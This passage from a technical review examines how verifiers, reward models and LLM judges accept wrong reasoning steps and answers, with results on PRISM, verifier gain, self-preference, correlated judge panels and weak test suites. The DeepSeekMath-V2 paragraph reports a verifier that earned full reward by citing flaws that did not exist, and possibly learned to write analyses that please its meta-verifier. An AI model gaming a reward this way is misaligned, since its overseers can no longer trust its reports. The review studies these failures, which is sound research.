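| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.29 | 50.89 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 58.2 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.25 | 73.92 |

*PRMBench* (2025) had already reported this leniency. ReasonEval-7B and another open model scored above 95% on correct steps but averaged 17% on wrong ones. GenPRM-7B is the exception, but it isn't necessarily better at telling correct steps from wrong ones. If a model accepted steps at random, its accuracies on correct and wrong steps would add up to 100, whatever share it accepted. The sum is 126 for both GenPRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, so by this measure they separate right from wrong equally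 well and differ mainly in how strict they are.

Imbalance in the training data probably doesn't fully explain the leniency. If it only raised every step's score by the same amount, more wrong steps would pass a fixed threshold, but the ranking of steps would stay the same. When Agrawal and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with the usual objective on data with one wrong step for each right one, it still accepted 67% of wrong steps, down from 69%. The Qwen team had originally trained that model on the team's own data, not PRM800K. That data may well have been imbalanced too, because the team deleted everything after the first wrong step, leaving at most one wrong step per solution.

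### PRISM

PRISM, the method with which Agrawal and colleagues retrained the Qwen model, compares a right and a wrong next step after the same partial solution, with scores $r^+$ and $r^-$, and minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-),$$

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the right step scores 0.85 and the wrong one 0.80. Cross-entropy treats the 0.80 as a large error and pushes it towards 0. PRISM only widens the gap. Agrawal and colleagues argue that this is safer, because a subtly wrong step shares most of its content with the right one, and punishing it harshly can lower the scores of sound reasoning too.

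PRM800K yielded about 26,000 pairs of right and wrong next steps. PRISM adds more pairs by taking a later step from the same solution and treating it as a wrong continuation of the current partial solution, which brings the total to about 220,000. Training begins with pairs that the model already separates clearly and moves on to closer ones. It leaves out pairs in which the model scores the wrong step higher, on the grounds that they are too hard to learn from reliably, although these are the clearest cases of the fault that PRISM is meant to correct.

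The results on PRMBench, in percent except for the benchmark's overall score, show what each ingredient added.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 69.3 | 4.3 | 65.5 |
| Cross-entropy, 132,000 pairs | 67.0 | 6.0 | 65.6 |
| Comparisons, 12,000 pairs | 61.1 | 7.1 | 67.0 |
| Comparisons, 12,000 pairs, easy to hard | 60.6 | 7.2 | 67.3 |
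| PRISM (comparisons, 132,000 pairs, easy to hard) | 47.1 | 12.7 | 68.0 |

Changing the objective helped, but the largest drop came with the larger dataset, which consists mostly of later steps used as examples of wrong ones. PRISM also gave a better trade-off between the two kinds of error when Agrawal and colleagues varied the acceptance threshold, so on this benchmark it did more than make the model stricter.

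A valid step that comes too early is a debatable negative example. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a solution to a quadratic equation that states the final root before the simplifications that lead to it. A reader can't check such a jump, and in a proof it would be a gap. The comparison also trains the model only to score the early step below the step that belongs there, not to judge it false.

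A capable solver may skip a simplification without making a mistake, and the order of steps is sometimes arbitrary. If a problem asks for the total price of some apples and pears, the solver can calculate either price first. Training on a solution that starts with the apples would teach the model to give a lower score to a solution that starts with the pears.

The detailed PRMBench results fit the idea that PRISM mainly taught the model about order. Scores rose from 55.0 to 66.0 for circular reasoning and from 57.7 to 62.4 for missing prerequisites, as *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) defines those categories. The score for contradictions between steps barely changed (67.4 to 67.5), and the score for overconfident errors fell from 78.5 to 75.6.

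By the third round of training, PRISM located the error in 72.6% of ProcessBench's flawed MATH solutions, up from 67.0%, but passed only 82.0% of the correct ones, down from 91.1%. Its overall score slipped from 77.2 to 77.0 on MATH and fell from 66.7 to 64.8 on OlympiadBench. We would expect this if the model had learned to reject sound steps because they came early, but nobody has separately tested how those negatives affect ProcessBench results.

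Agrawal and colleagues report that PRISM improved accuracy by up to 33% in best-of-n and up to 22% in guided decoding, where the verifier scores partial solutions and the system extends the most promising ones. The tests covered 100 MATH-500 problems, the 2024 AIME competition and programming tasks. The best-of-n gains were especially large when the generator was a Llama model rather than a model related to the Qwen verifier. But both methods chose the final answer by a score-weighted vote, so the gains don't show that the single top-scored trace became more reliable.

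They also used PRISM as the reward for training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The trained model's accuracy was 42.5% on GSM8K, compared with 31.2% when trained with the original reward model, and 15.8% compared with 14.2% on MATH-500. On OlympiadBench, its accuracy was lower, at 4.0% compared with 5.0%. The published comparison doesn't include the model's accuracy before training, so it's unclear whether either reward model helped.

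### Other training remedies

Jia and colleagues went back to final-answer labels and tried to infer the wrong steps from them. Their reward model estimates, after each step, the probability $p_t$ that the solution so far contains an error. Training then compares the right-or-wrong label for the whole solution with a weighted average,

$$\hat p = \sum_t w_t p_t, \qquad w_t \propto e^{p_t/\alpha},$$

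in which the most suspicious points count most. A small α concentrates the weight on the highest estimate. Using only the highest one failed, because the model learned to judge the final step and gave meaningless values to all the others. The weighted version scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, well above the 27.8 for sampled labels but below the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues obtained with human labels.

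Jia and colleagues acknowledge that right answers reached through flawed reasoning violate their assumption, and another of their experiments suggests that this matters a good deal. They used human step labels from PRM800K to label each solution as sound or unsound overall, then trained a model on only those overall labels. It nearly matched a model trained on the step labels themselves. One label per solution may therefore be enough if it reflects the reasoning and not just the answer. This experiment used a different base model, though, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the others.

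Another weakness of fixed datasets is that they contain only the mistakes their generators happened to make. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trained a second model to turn correct steps into wrong ones that still fool the reward model. The second model gains a point for each success, gets nothing if the reward model catches the error, and loses a point if the step is still correct. The reward model trains on these steps and an equal number of correct ones.

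Juneja and colleagues report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest earlier reward model. Weighting the five mathematics benchmarks equally gives smaller average gains, between 1.8 and 2.9 points, for the four generators in their main comparison. The method never beat the strongest rival on MATH-500, which resembles its training data, so the improvement came from less familiar problems. A program labels rewritten steps as right or wrong by comparing their wording, numbers and order of operations with a reference solution, so it may label an unusual but valid step as an error.

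In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found a loophole in the training of a verifier for proofs. Experts had graded each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its grade came to theirs. It could therefore earn the full reward by grading a flawed proof correctly while citing flaws that did not exist. Shao and colleagues trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the cited flaws were real and justified the grade, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its grades stayed the same. The meta-verifier also measured that quality, so part of the rise may have come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier scores highly.

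The second checker, the meta-verifier, also made it possible to label new proofs automatically. For each proof, the verifier writes many analyses, and the meta-verifier checks every reported flaw several times. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest grade pass this check, the proof gets that grade. If no analysis contains a confirmed flaw, the proof gets full marks. This procedure replaced human graders entirely in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues found that its labels agreed well with expert judgment. Using more analyses makes it more likely that one will catch a flaw, but they all come from the same verifier, so a proof whose only flaw it consistently overlooks enters the next round's training data with full marks.

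## Do language models accept mistakes that resemble their own?

A mistake that a verifier always misses does the most harm when the generator makes it often. This is most likely when the generator and verifier are the same model, or related models trained on similar data. Such pairings are common because developers can simply prompt the model that wrote the solutions to check them too.

### Verifier gain

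*When Does Verification Pay Off?* compared such pairings with pairings of less closely related models. It tested 37 open models from 2025 and earlier, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Of its nine benchmarks, two contain mathematics problems, four contain questions on science, social science and general knowledge, and three contain generated puzzles such as Sudoku. Each verifier read a problem and a solution, reasoned about them, and then judged the solution "correct" or "incorrect".

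A verifier's accuracy says little about how useful it is. If a generator is right 80% of the time, a verifier that accepts everything is also right 80% of the time, yet it improves nothing. Verifier gain avoids this problem because it subtracts the generator's accuracy from the verifier's precision. In the notation of the success formula, it is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{p(1-p)(\tau - f)}{\tau p + f(1-p)}.$$

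The gain is zero when the verifier accepts right and wrong solutions at the same rate, and it can never exceed 1 − *p*.

Verifier gain describes the improvement from rejection sampling with unlimited attempts, so it tracked the measured improvement more closely when the generator had up to ten attempts than when it had three. A developer can estimate verifier gain without running rejection sampling, by having the verifier judge a set of labelled solutions once.

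### Own, same-family and cross-family solutions

The main comparison used 21 fully trained models from four families: Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek. A family here is a series of models that differ mainly in size.

| Whose solutions the model checks | False-positive rate as the verifier gets better at solving | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | Rises | Smallest, and no larger for better solvers |
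| Those of its own family | Rises | In between |
| Those of other families | Falls slightly | Largest |

The contrast was largest for Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the two strongest families, which gained almost nothing from checking their own solutions. Gains were larger for mathematics and logic puzzles than for factual questions, where checking an answer requires much the same knowledge as producing it.

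Part of the difference in gain arises because a more accurate generator leaves less room for improvement. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones has a gain of 32 percentage points when the generator is right half the time, but only 8 points when it is right 90% of the time. A strong model is in the second situation when it checks its own solutions, but the other models whose solutions it checks are weaker on average.

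The false-positive rates have no such ceiling, but they could rise even if a strong model treated its own mistakes exactly like any others. Its wrong solutions come from the problems that are hard for it, and those problems are probably hard for it to check as well.

Some pairs that the study labels "cross-family" are closely related, because its DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further. The measured advantage of an unrelated verifier is therefore probably too small.

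The similarity of two models' solutions is a more direct measure of how related the models are. The researchers used a text-embedding model to turn each solution into a list of numbers, then averaged the similarity of the two models' solutions over all problems. Among 132 pairs of different models, verifiers accepted more wrong solutions from generators whose solutions resembled their own, both within and across families. In cross-family pairs, verifier gain fell as similarity rose. Within families, the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

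A second measure of similarity, the probability that the verifier assigned to the generator's text, also rose with the false-positive rate. But neither measure separates shared mistakes from shared style or strength. Two strong reasoning models that write long solutions with a lot of backtracking will score as similar, and a strong generator's mistakes tend to be hard for any verifier to catch. The 132 pairs also come from only 12 models, so they are far from independent.

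Reasoning training made the pattern stronger. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* compared the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after this training, which raised their average solving accuracy by 8.2% and 35.4% respectively. Afterwards, both families accepted more of their own wrong solutions and gained less from checking themselves, but they became better at verifying other families' solutions. Again, self-checking must have helped less partly because the models' solutions had improved, leaving fewer mistakes to fix.

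### Models that already check while solving

Strong models may gain little from a separate check because they have already checked their work. The researchers searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" and found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Earlier checking could also explain the high false-positive rates. Suppose a model's first drafts are right on 60 problems out of 100. It recognises every correct solution and can spot the mistake in 30 of the 40 wrong drafts, but not in the other 10.

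| | No checking while solving | Checks and repairs while solving |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 60 | 90 |
| Wrong solutions | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong solutions accepted by a separate check | 10 (25%) | 10 (100%) |
| Precision | 86% | 90% |
| Verifier gain | 26 points | 0 |

The model's ability to spot mistakes is the same in both columns, and its final answers are better in the right-hand column. It looks like a very poor judge of its own work there, by both measures, because the only wrong solutions left are the ones it cannot recognise.

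The evidence for this explanation is weak, though. The phrases show that a model wrote words that usually go with checking, but not whether it found any mistakes. The four families also differ in age, training and strength, any of which could explain the difference in gain. A better test would stop a model from checking while it solves and measure whether the benefit of a separate check returns. The explanation makes little difference to someone choosing a verifier, because in either case the generator tends to miss the remaining mistakes, and another model has a better chance of catching them.

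*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training small models to check their own solutions made them much more accurate at it, and that the improvement carried over to checking other models' solutions. A model can improve at both and still be more lenient towards its own mistakes.

### Own answers or hard questions?

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, asked eleven models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families to choose between their own answers and those of seven other models. The questions came from MATH-500, MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge) and a programming benchmark. Each model judged every pair of answers twice, once in each order, and could declare a tie.

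The strong models were usually right when they preferred their own answers. In MATH-500 pairs with exactly one right answer, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, that answer was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still preferred it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because its own answer was seldom the wrong one. On MATH-500 and MMLU, better solvers were more likely than weaker ones to prefer their own answer when it was wrong.

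But this design can't distinguish a judge that favours its own answer from one that doesn't understand the question. A model that got a problem wrong might be misled by any plausible wrong answer to it, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added a control for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* For each question that a judge had answered wrongly, they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer and had the judge compare that with the same competing answer as before. A judge that really prefers its own answers should be more likely to vote for its own wrong answer than for the substitute.

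The table gives the average probability (in percent) that a judge voted for its own wrong answer, and that probability minus the figure for the substitutes (in percentage points).

| Judge | MATH-500, own wrong answer | MATH-500, excess | MMLU, own wrong answer | MMLU, excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.9 | −4.7 | 35.5 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 42.7 | 1.4 | 43.2 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.4 | −3.8 | 65.4 | 23.3 |
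| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7 | 9.4 | 52.8 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1 | 20.0 | 62.0 | 19.3 |

Across all the experiments, which also covered summaries, translations and other tasks, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. On MATH-500, only two of the eleven judges still had a statistically significant excess, and the larger of the two, for Qwen2.5-72B, is based on 20 questions. Self-preference remained more common on MMLU, where seven of the eleven had a significant excess.

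The control also weakens the evidence for a proposed remedy. Chen and colleagues found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. When Roytburg and colleagues tested step-by-step reasoning against their control, the results were inconsistent, and the Qwen models' self-preference tended to increase.

These results concern whether a judge favours its own solutions, but a judge can accept mistakes like its own without favouring itself as an author. If it compares solutions with its own answer, it will probably accept any solution that makes the same mistake, whichever model wrote it, so subtracting one rate from the other gives zero. The control therefore removes the effect of shared mistakes as well as the effect of hard questions. In best-of-n or rejection sampling, however, accepting the shared mistake is harmful regardless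 of which model wrote the solution.

### Own mistakes on medical images

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in questions about medical images. They tested six open models, each with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, on five datasets. When the models checked their own answers, they accepted about seven in ten of the wrong ones.

To find out whether this was general leniency, Jin and colleagues collected the wrong answers of all six models and had every model judge every one of them, without saying which model had written it. This produced 122,364 judgments of 20,394 wrong answers. They then fitted a statistical model to the probability *P* that verifier *v* accepts a wrong answer by generator *g* to a question from dataset *d*:

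$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a_v + b_g + c_d + s_v\,\mathbf{1}[v=g] + u.$$

Here $a_v$ is the verifier's general leniency, $b_g$ reflects how convincing the generator's mistakes are to all verifiers, and $c_d$ accounts for differences between datasets. The bracket is 1 when the verifier is judging its own answer and 0 otherwise. The last term, *u*, covers random variation between questions, between answers, and in how each verifier handles each question.

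The odds that a verifier accepts a wrong answer rise by a factor of $e^{s_v}$ when the answer is its own. This factor ranged from 2.3 for Lingshu-7B to 8.5 for MedGemma-1.5-4B, and was statistically significant for all six verifiers. If a verifier accepts 60% of comparable mistakes by other models, it would accept 78% of its own at a factor of 2.3 and 93% at a factor of 8.5.

These factors may still include some of the effect that Roytburg and colleagues removed. A model's own mistakes are all on questions it got wrong, whereas other models' mistakes include some on questions it could answer. The term *u* only partly allows for this, because it treats a verifier's trouble with a question as unrelated to whether the verifier got that question wrong. Some of the questions also have only two possible answers, so every wrong answer to them is the same, and a verifier that would itself answer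 "yes" will accept "yes" from any model.

Another experiment by Jin and colleagues suggests that this kind of agreement explains much of the effect. They hid the wrong answer and asked the verifier to solve the problem again from scratch. In 79% of cases it gave the same wrong answer or one compatible with it. In a regraded sample of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8% of the new attempts were correct. The verifier could therefore repeat the mistake without seeing its earlier answer or recognising its own style.

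The models also favoured their own correct answers. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, they accepted their own wrong answers about 18 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own right answers about 10 points more often than other models'. The difference of 7 points suggests that the preference is stronger for mistakes, but more than half of that difference comes from one model, Gemma-4-E4B. A verifier that simply agrees with itself would accept more of both its right and its wrong answers. Its precision would fall only if the acceptance rate for wrong answers rose by a larger factor than the rate for right ones.

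Asking a narrower question helped. In a method called MirageCheck, the model answers the original question again without seeing its first answer. It then turns the difference between the two answers into a specific question about the image, such as which side a lesion is on. A new call to the model answers that question without seeing either earlier answer, and a final call decides which of the two earlier answers the result supports.

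MirageCheck cut the average false-positive rate from 73% to 40%. The published averages imply that the true-positive rate also fell, from about 84% to 62%, so the ratio of true-positive rate to false-positive rate rose from 1.15 to 1.57. The verifier accepted fewer answers and got better at telling right ones from wrong ones, but it was still weak. All six models were poor judges to begin with, so the own-mistake effect may be quite different in size for strong models checking written mathematics.

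### When more judges lower precision

A majority vote among several judges can reduce errors if the judges make mistakes independently. For example, if each judge is right 70% of the time, a majority of nine is right 90% of the time. But some wrong answers convince most judges, and a majority vote is more likely than a single judge to accept them.

Iyengar gives each solution its own acceptance probability *q*, the chance that a single call to a judge approves it. A majority vote pushes that chance towards whichever verdict is more common. With unlimited calls, every solution with *q* above one half passes and every solution with *q* below one half fails. Let $T_k$ and $F_k$ be the shares of correct and wrong solutions that pass a majority vote of *k* calls. The odds of a correct submission depend on their ratio, so *k* calls give a lower precision than one call exactly when

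$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}.$$

In words, precision falls when voting raises false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

Suppose 60% of wrong answers are convincing and fool each judge with probability 0.8, while the other 40% fool each judge with probability 0.2. Correct answers pass with probability 0.97, and half of the solutions are correct.

| Judge calls per solution | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions accepted | Precision |
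|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.0% | 97.0% | 63.4% |
| 3 | 57.9% | 99.7% | 63.3% |
| 9 | 59.6% | over 99.9% | 62.7% |
| Unlimited | 60.0% | 100% | 62.5% |

Voting rejects unconvincing mistakes, but it also accepts convincing ones that a single judge would sometimes have caught. Correct answers already passed almost every time, so voting can raise their acceptance rate only slightly.

The result changes if the judges are stricter with correct answers. If each call approves a correct answer with probability 0.6, unlimited voting raises true acceptances from 60% to 100%. Precision rises from 52% to 62.5%, even though the same wrong answers get through as in the earlier example. So voting can increase false acceptances without being harmful. The condition applies only when the system has many solutions to choose from. With few solutions, extra calls also change how often the judges reject all of them.

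The MATH-500 sample described earlier, in which a third of the 11,015 wrong solutions were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, comes close to the harmful case. Replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such calls raised the acceptance rate of wrong solutions from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.05, and that of correct solutions from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.03.

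Those pooled figures meet the condition for harm, but the share of problems solved changed by only −0.3 to +0.1 percentage points, depending on the number of candidates. Iyengar also checked each problem separately and found that nine calls lowered the precision ceiling on 61% of them. The average ceiling barely changed because gains on the other problems offset the losses.

On the GPQA science questions, the same procedure multiplied the acceptance of wrong answers by 0.75 and of correct ones by 1.07. The ceiling rose on 86% of the questions, from 57% to 64% on average, which explains the 4.8-point gain reported earlier for 64 candidates. With four candidates, the gain was only 1.2 points. More of the wrong answers on GPQA must have been accepted by only a minority of the judges, which is when voting works.

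### Correlated panels

Judges from different companies aren't necessarily independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Most of the tests concerned language inference. In two of them, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In a third, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. The majority opinion of 100 people served as the correct answer.

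To measure how far the judges' mistakes overlapped, Kohli recorded for each item which judges were wrong and calculated the average correlation $\bar\phi$ between pairs of judges. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

For the first dataset, MNLI, the average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could raise this to at most about 2.6. The table compares the panel's accuracy, in percent, with that of its best member and with a simulation in which the judges kept their individual error rates but erred independently on items of similar difficulty. The fourth test used pairs of responses from RewardBench.

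| Test | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Independent judges (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

A developer needs labelled data to know which judge is best, so a panel can still be a reasonable choice when there is none. But agreement within the panel was much weaker evidence of a correct answer than it appeared. On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

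The inference items are a harsh test because Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagree. When all nine models disagree with a narrow human majority, the label may be as debatable as their verdict. But on easier items, where at least 80% of people agreed, the models' mistakes still overlapped enough that the panel was worth only 2.7 votes. None of the four tests is a mathematics benchmark. Iyengar's results for GPQA also show that extra judge calls can be worthwhile even when mistakes overlap.

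Judges from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than judges from different developers. On MNLI, the two same-developer pairs had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for the other pairs. The three most correlated pairs all came from different developers, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. These results are compatible with the finding that models verify other families' solutions better than their own, because Kohli compared judges with each other and not with the generator. But knowing that a second judge comes from a different developer is weak evidence that it will catch what the first one missed. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each of the seven developers, the effective number of votes fell to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

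## When do verifiers miss the most wrong answers?

A verifier's false-positive rate depends on which model generated the answers. The same verifier can reject two-thirds of one model's wrong answers and only a sixth of another's. Its errors also vary with the difficulty of the problem and the kind of work it judges.

### Stronger generators

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models and GPT-4o, all from 2024 and 2025. Each model served as both generator and verifier, which gave 225 pairings. Twelve benchmarks supplied 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions, and 901 questions in logic, reading and science. The verifiers reasoned in writing before giving a verdict.

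Strong generators fail mostly on hard problems, so a plain comparison would confuse the generator's strength with the problem's difficulty. To avoid this, Zhou and colleagues kept only the problems on which every generator had produced at least one wrong solution, and compared one wrong solution per problem from each. False-positive rates still rose substantially with the generator's strength, in all three subject areas and for nearly every verifier. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong mathematics solutions and 83% of Qwen3-32B's. (Qwen3-32B comes from the same developer as the verifier, so some of that gap may reflect their similarity.)

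Zhou and colleagues suggest that weak generators' mistakes are easier to detect. A strong model that overlooks a case tends to carry the mistake through consistently, so its solution looks sound. The team used GPT-4.1-mini to search 98,782 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic arithmetic or factual errors, and missing final answers. Stronger generators made fewer of these errors, which agrees with the earlier evidence that reward models respond to internal consistency.

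The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation across 15 generators. GPT-4.1-mini is in effect also a verifier, and may miss slips in strong generators' solutions for the same reasons the other verifiers do. A more direct test would take wrong solutions from a single generator and compare how often verifiers accept those with surface errors and those without.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, found a similar pattern with other judges. Three small commercial models judged answers from three generators with 7 to 8 billion parameters and from four much larger ones, including DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4. The judges tended to do worst on the most accurate generators, mainly because they accepted a larger share of those generators' wrong answers.

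Training a generator on human preferences may also make its mistakes harder for judges to catch. Zhu and colleagues studied wrong GSM8K answers from Tulu-3.1-8B that judges had accepted when shown the answer alone. When also shown the reasoning, the judges rejected 72% of these answers from the version trained on example responses, but only 60% from the version further trained on preferences between responses. The two versions may fail on different questions, so harder questions could account for some of the drop. Zhu and colleagues attribute it to more fluent writing, but judges did not get better at spotting errors when the solutions were rewritten in a different style, so fluency alone does not seem to fully explain the drop.

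### A weak generator with a verifier

If a verifier catches more of a weak generator's mistakes, it should also help that generator more. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter solutions by two Google models from 2024, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B, and measured the average accuracy of the solutions it accepted. Filtering cut the larger model's lead from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5 on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, which the study's 15 models solved 70–80% of the time on average. Across whole subject areas, verification typically closed 30–50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator.

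Some of this narrowing would happen even if the verifier treated both generators alike. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct solutions from either.

| Generator | Accuracy of one attempt | Wrong solutions accepted | Accuracy of accepted solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% | 30% | 82% |
| Strong, mistakes equally easy to catch | 80% | 30% | 92% |
| Strong, mistakes harder to catch | 80% | 70% | 84% |

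If the verifier has the same error rates on both generators, filtering cuts the strong generator's lead from 20 points to about 10, because the strong generator has fewer mistakes to remove. If the verifier also misses more of the strong generator's mistakes, the lead falls to 2 points.

A better verifier did not help much with strong generators. GPT-4o had little advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B in checking their solutions, and filtering with either raised accuracy by at most about 10 points. Both verifiers are old, so we can't infer much from this result about how a current model would do with the same solutions.

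### Weak test suites

Wrong programs from stronger models are also more likely to pass test suites, even though writing style cannot affect the result of running a program. Iyengar used the original HumanEval tests as the verifier and the much larger HumanEval+ suite to decide which programs were really correct. Of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, 1.5% passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between a model's accuracy and the share of its wrong programs that passed was 0.97. On MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, the correlation was 0.95 across ten models.

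Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but their 2024 paper measured a different quantity, the share of passing programs that were wrong. It found the opposite trend, with a higher share for weaker models. Both findings can be true because strong models write few wrong programs. Suppose two models each write 1,000 programs, every correct program passes, and their false-positive rates are the lowest and highest that Iyengar measured.

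| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong programs | 900 | 100 |
| Wrong programs that pass | 14 | 31 |
| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 12% | 3% |

The strong model's wrong programs pass the tests about twenty times as often as the weak model's, yet a passing program from the strong model is more likely to be correct. The practical risk is in reusing a false-positive rate measured on the weak model. A developer who did so would expect one or two of the strong model's 100 wrong programs to pass, but 31 do.

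The kinds of mistake may explain why the rate rises. Stroebl and colleagues examined ten wrong programs that had passed the original tests, and found logical errors, unhandled special cases and code that was too slow on large inputs. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it converted decimals to whole numbers. The original tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers. A weak model's wrong program presumably fails more often at the main task, where almost any test would expose it.

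The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of model strength. A model's false-positive rate leaves out tasks on which it writes no wrong programs, so the rates for different models come from different tasks. GPT-4o's few failures are probably concentrated on tasks with special cases that the original tests don't cover, and a weak model's wrong programs might pass the tests on those tasks too. Some of those special cases are debatable. Stroebl and colleagues mention programs that failed the larger suite because they raised an error when given an empty list instead of returning an empty list, although the task didn't specify which to do.

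### Shifted scores

Iyengar argues that reward models accept a stronger generator's wrong answers more often because of calibration. Iyengar tested 19 reward models on MATH-500 solutions from two generators, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. With the same acceptance threshold for both generators, 16 of the 19 reward models accepted the stronger generator's wrong answers more often. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed. Only 9 of the 19 reward models then accepted the stronger generator's wrong answers more often, about what chance would produce.

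This would happen if reward models gave the stronger generator's solutions higher scores whether they were right or wrong. Suppose the weaker generator's correct answers average 2 and its wrong ones 0, while the stronger generator's average 2.5 and 0.5, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Generator | Threshold | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
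|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0.72 | 90% | 24% |
| Stronger | 0.72 | 96% | 41% |
| Stronger | 1.22 | 90% | 24% |

The reward model separates correct from wrong answers equally well for both generators, and raising the threshold by half a point removes the extra false positives. The shift in scores would not affect best-of-n on one generator's traces, since their ranking stays the same. It matters when traces from several generators compete, because the stronger generator's wrong answers score higher relative to the weaker one's correct answers.

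Iyengar's evidence is limited to two generators from one family and one benchmark. Counting reward models also ignores the size of the differences. A threshold that accepts 90% of correct answers provides little information about the highest scores, which determine the answer that best-of-n selects.

Calibration might also explain the results for judges. Zhou and colleagues found that generator strength had a large effect on how often judges accepted wrong solutions and only a small effect on how often they accepted correct ones. The second effect may be small because the acceptance rate for correct solutions was already close to its maximum. Suppose a judge gives each solution an internal score and accepts any solution above a fixed cut-off. If the scores follow bell curves, a shift large enough to raise the false-positive rate from 32% to 83% would raise a true-positive rate of 90% only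 to 99.7%. We therefore cannot tell from verdicts alone whether a judge has become worse at telling right from wrong or merely more lenient.

Leniency and an inability to detect mistakes do the same harm to a system that uses the verdicts as they are, but they need different remedies. A stricter standard for strong generators would correct leniency but wouldn't help a verifier that can't detect the mistakes.

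### Hard problems

Verifiers reject more correct solutions on hard problems. Zhou and colleagues ranked problems by how often the 15 models solved them, and the share of correct solutions that verifiers accepted rose steadily from the hardest quarter to the easiest. Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they reject a correct solution when their own is wrong. When GPT-4o rejected correct solutions to hard problems, 39.1% of its written judgments contained a mistake in its own working. Most of the rejections therefore remain unexplained, unless GPT-4.1-mini, which checked the judgments for mistakes, missed many of them.

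For wrong solutions, the findings conflict:

- Zhou and colleagues saw no clear relationship between difficulty and false-positive rates for ordinary models.
- Two Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before judging accepted fewer wrong solutions on easier problems.
- On the GPQA science questions, Iyengar found that judges accepted more answers of both kinds on easier questions, and a model that checked software repairs was also more lenient on easy issues.

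The results may conflict because different generators wrote the wrong solutions. Strong generators rarely fail on easy problems, so the wrong solutions there come disproportionately from weak generators, whose mistakes are easier to catch. In a pool of 15 generators, this could hide a judge's greater tendency to accept wrong solutions to easy problems. Iyengar's GPQA candidates all came from one generator, so the mix of generators could not change with difficulty.

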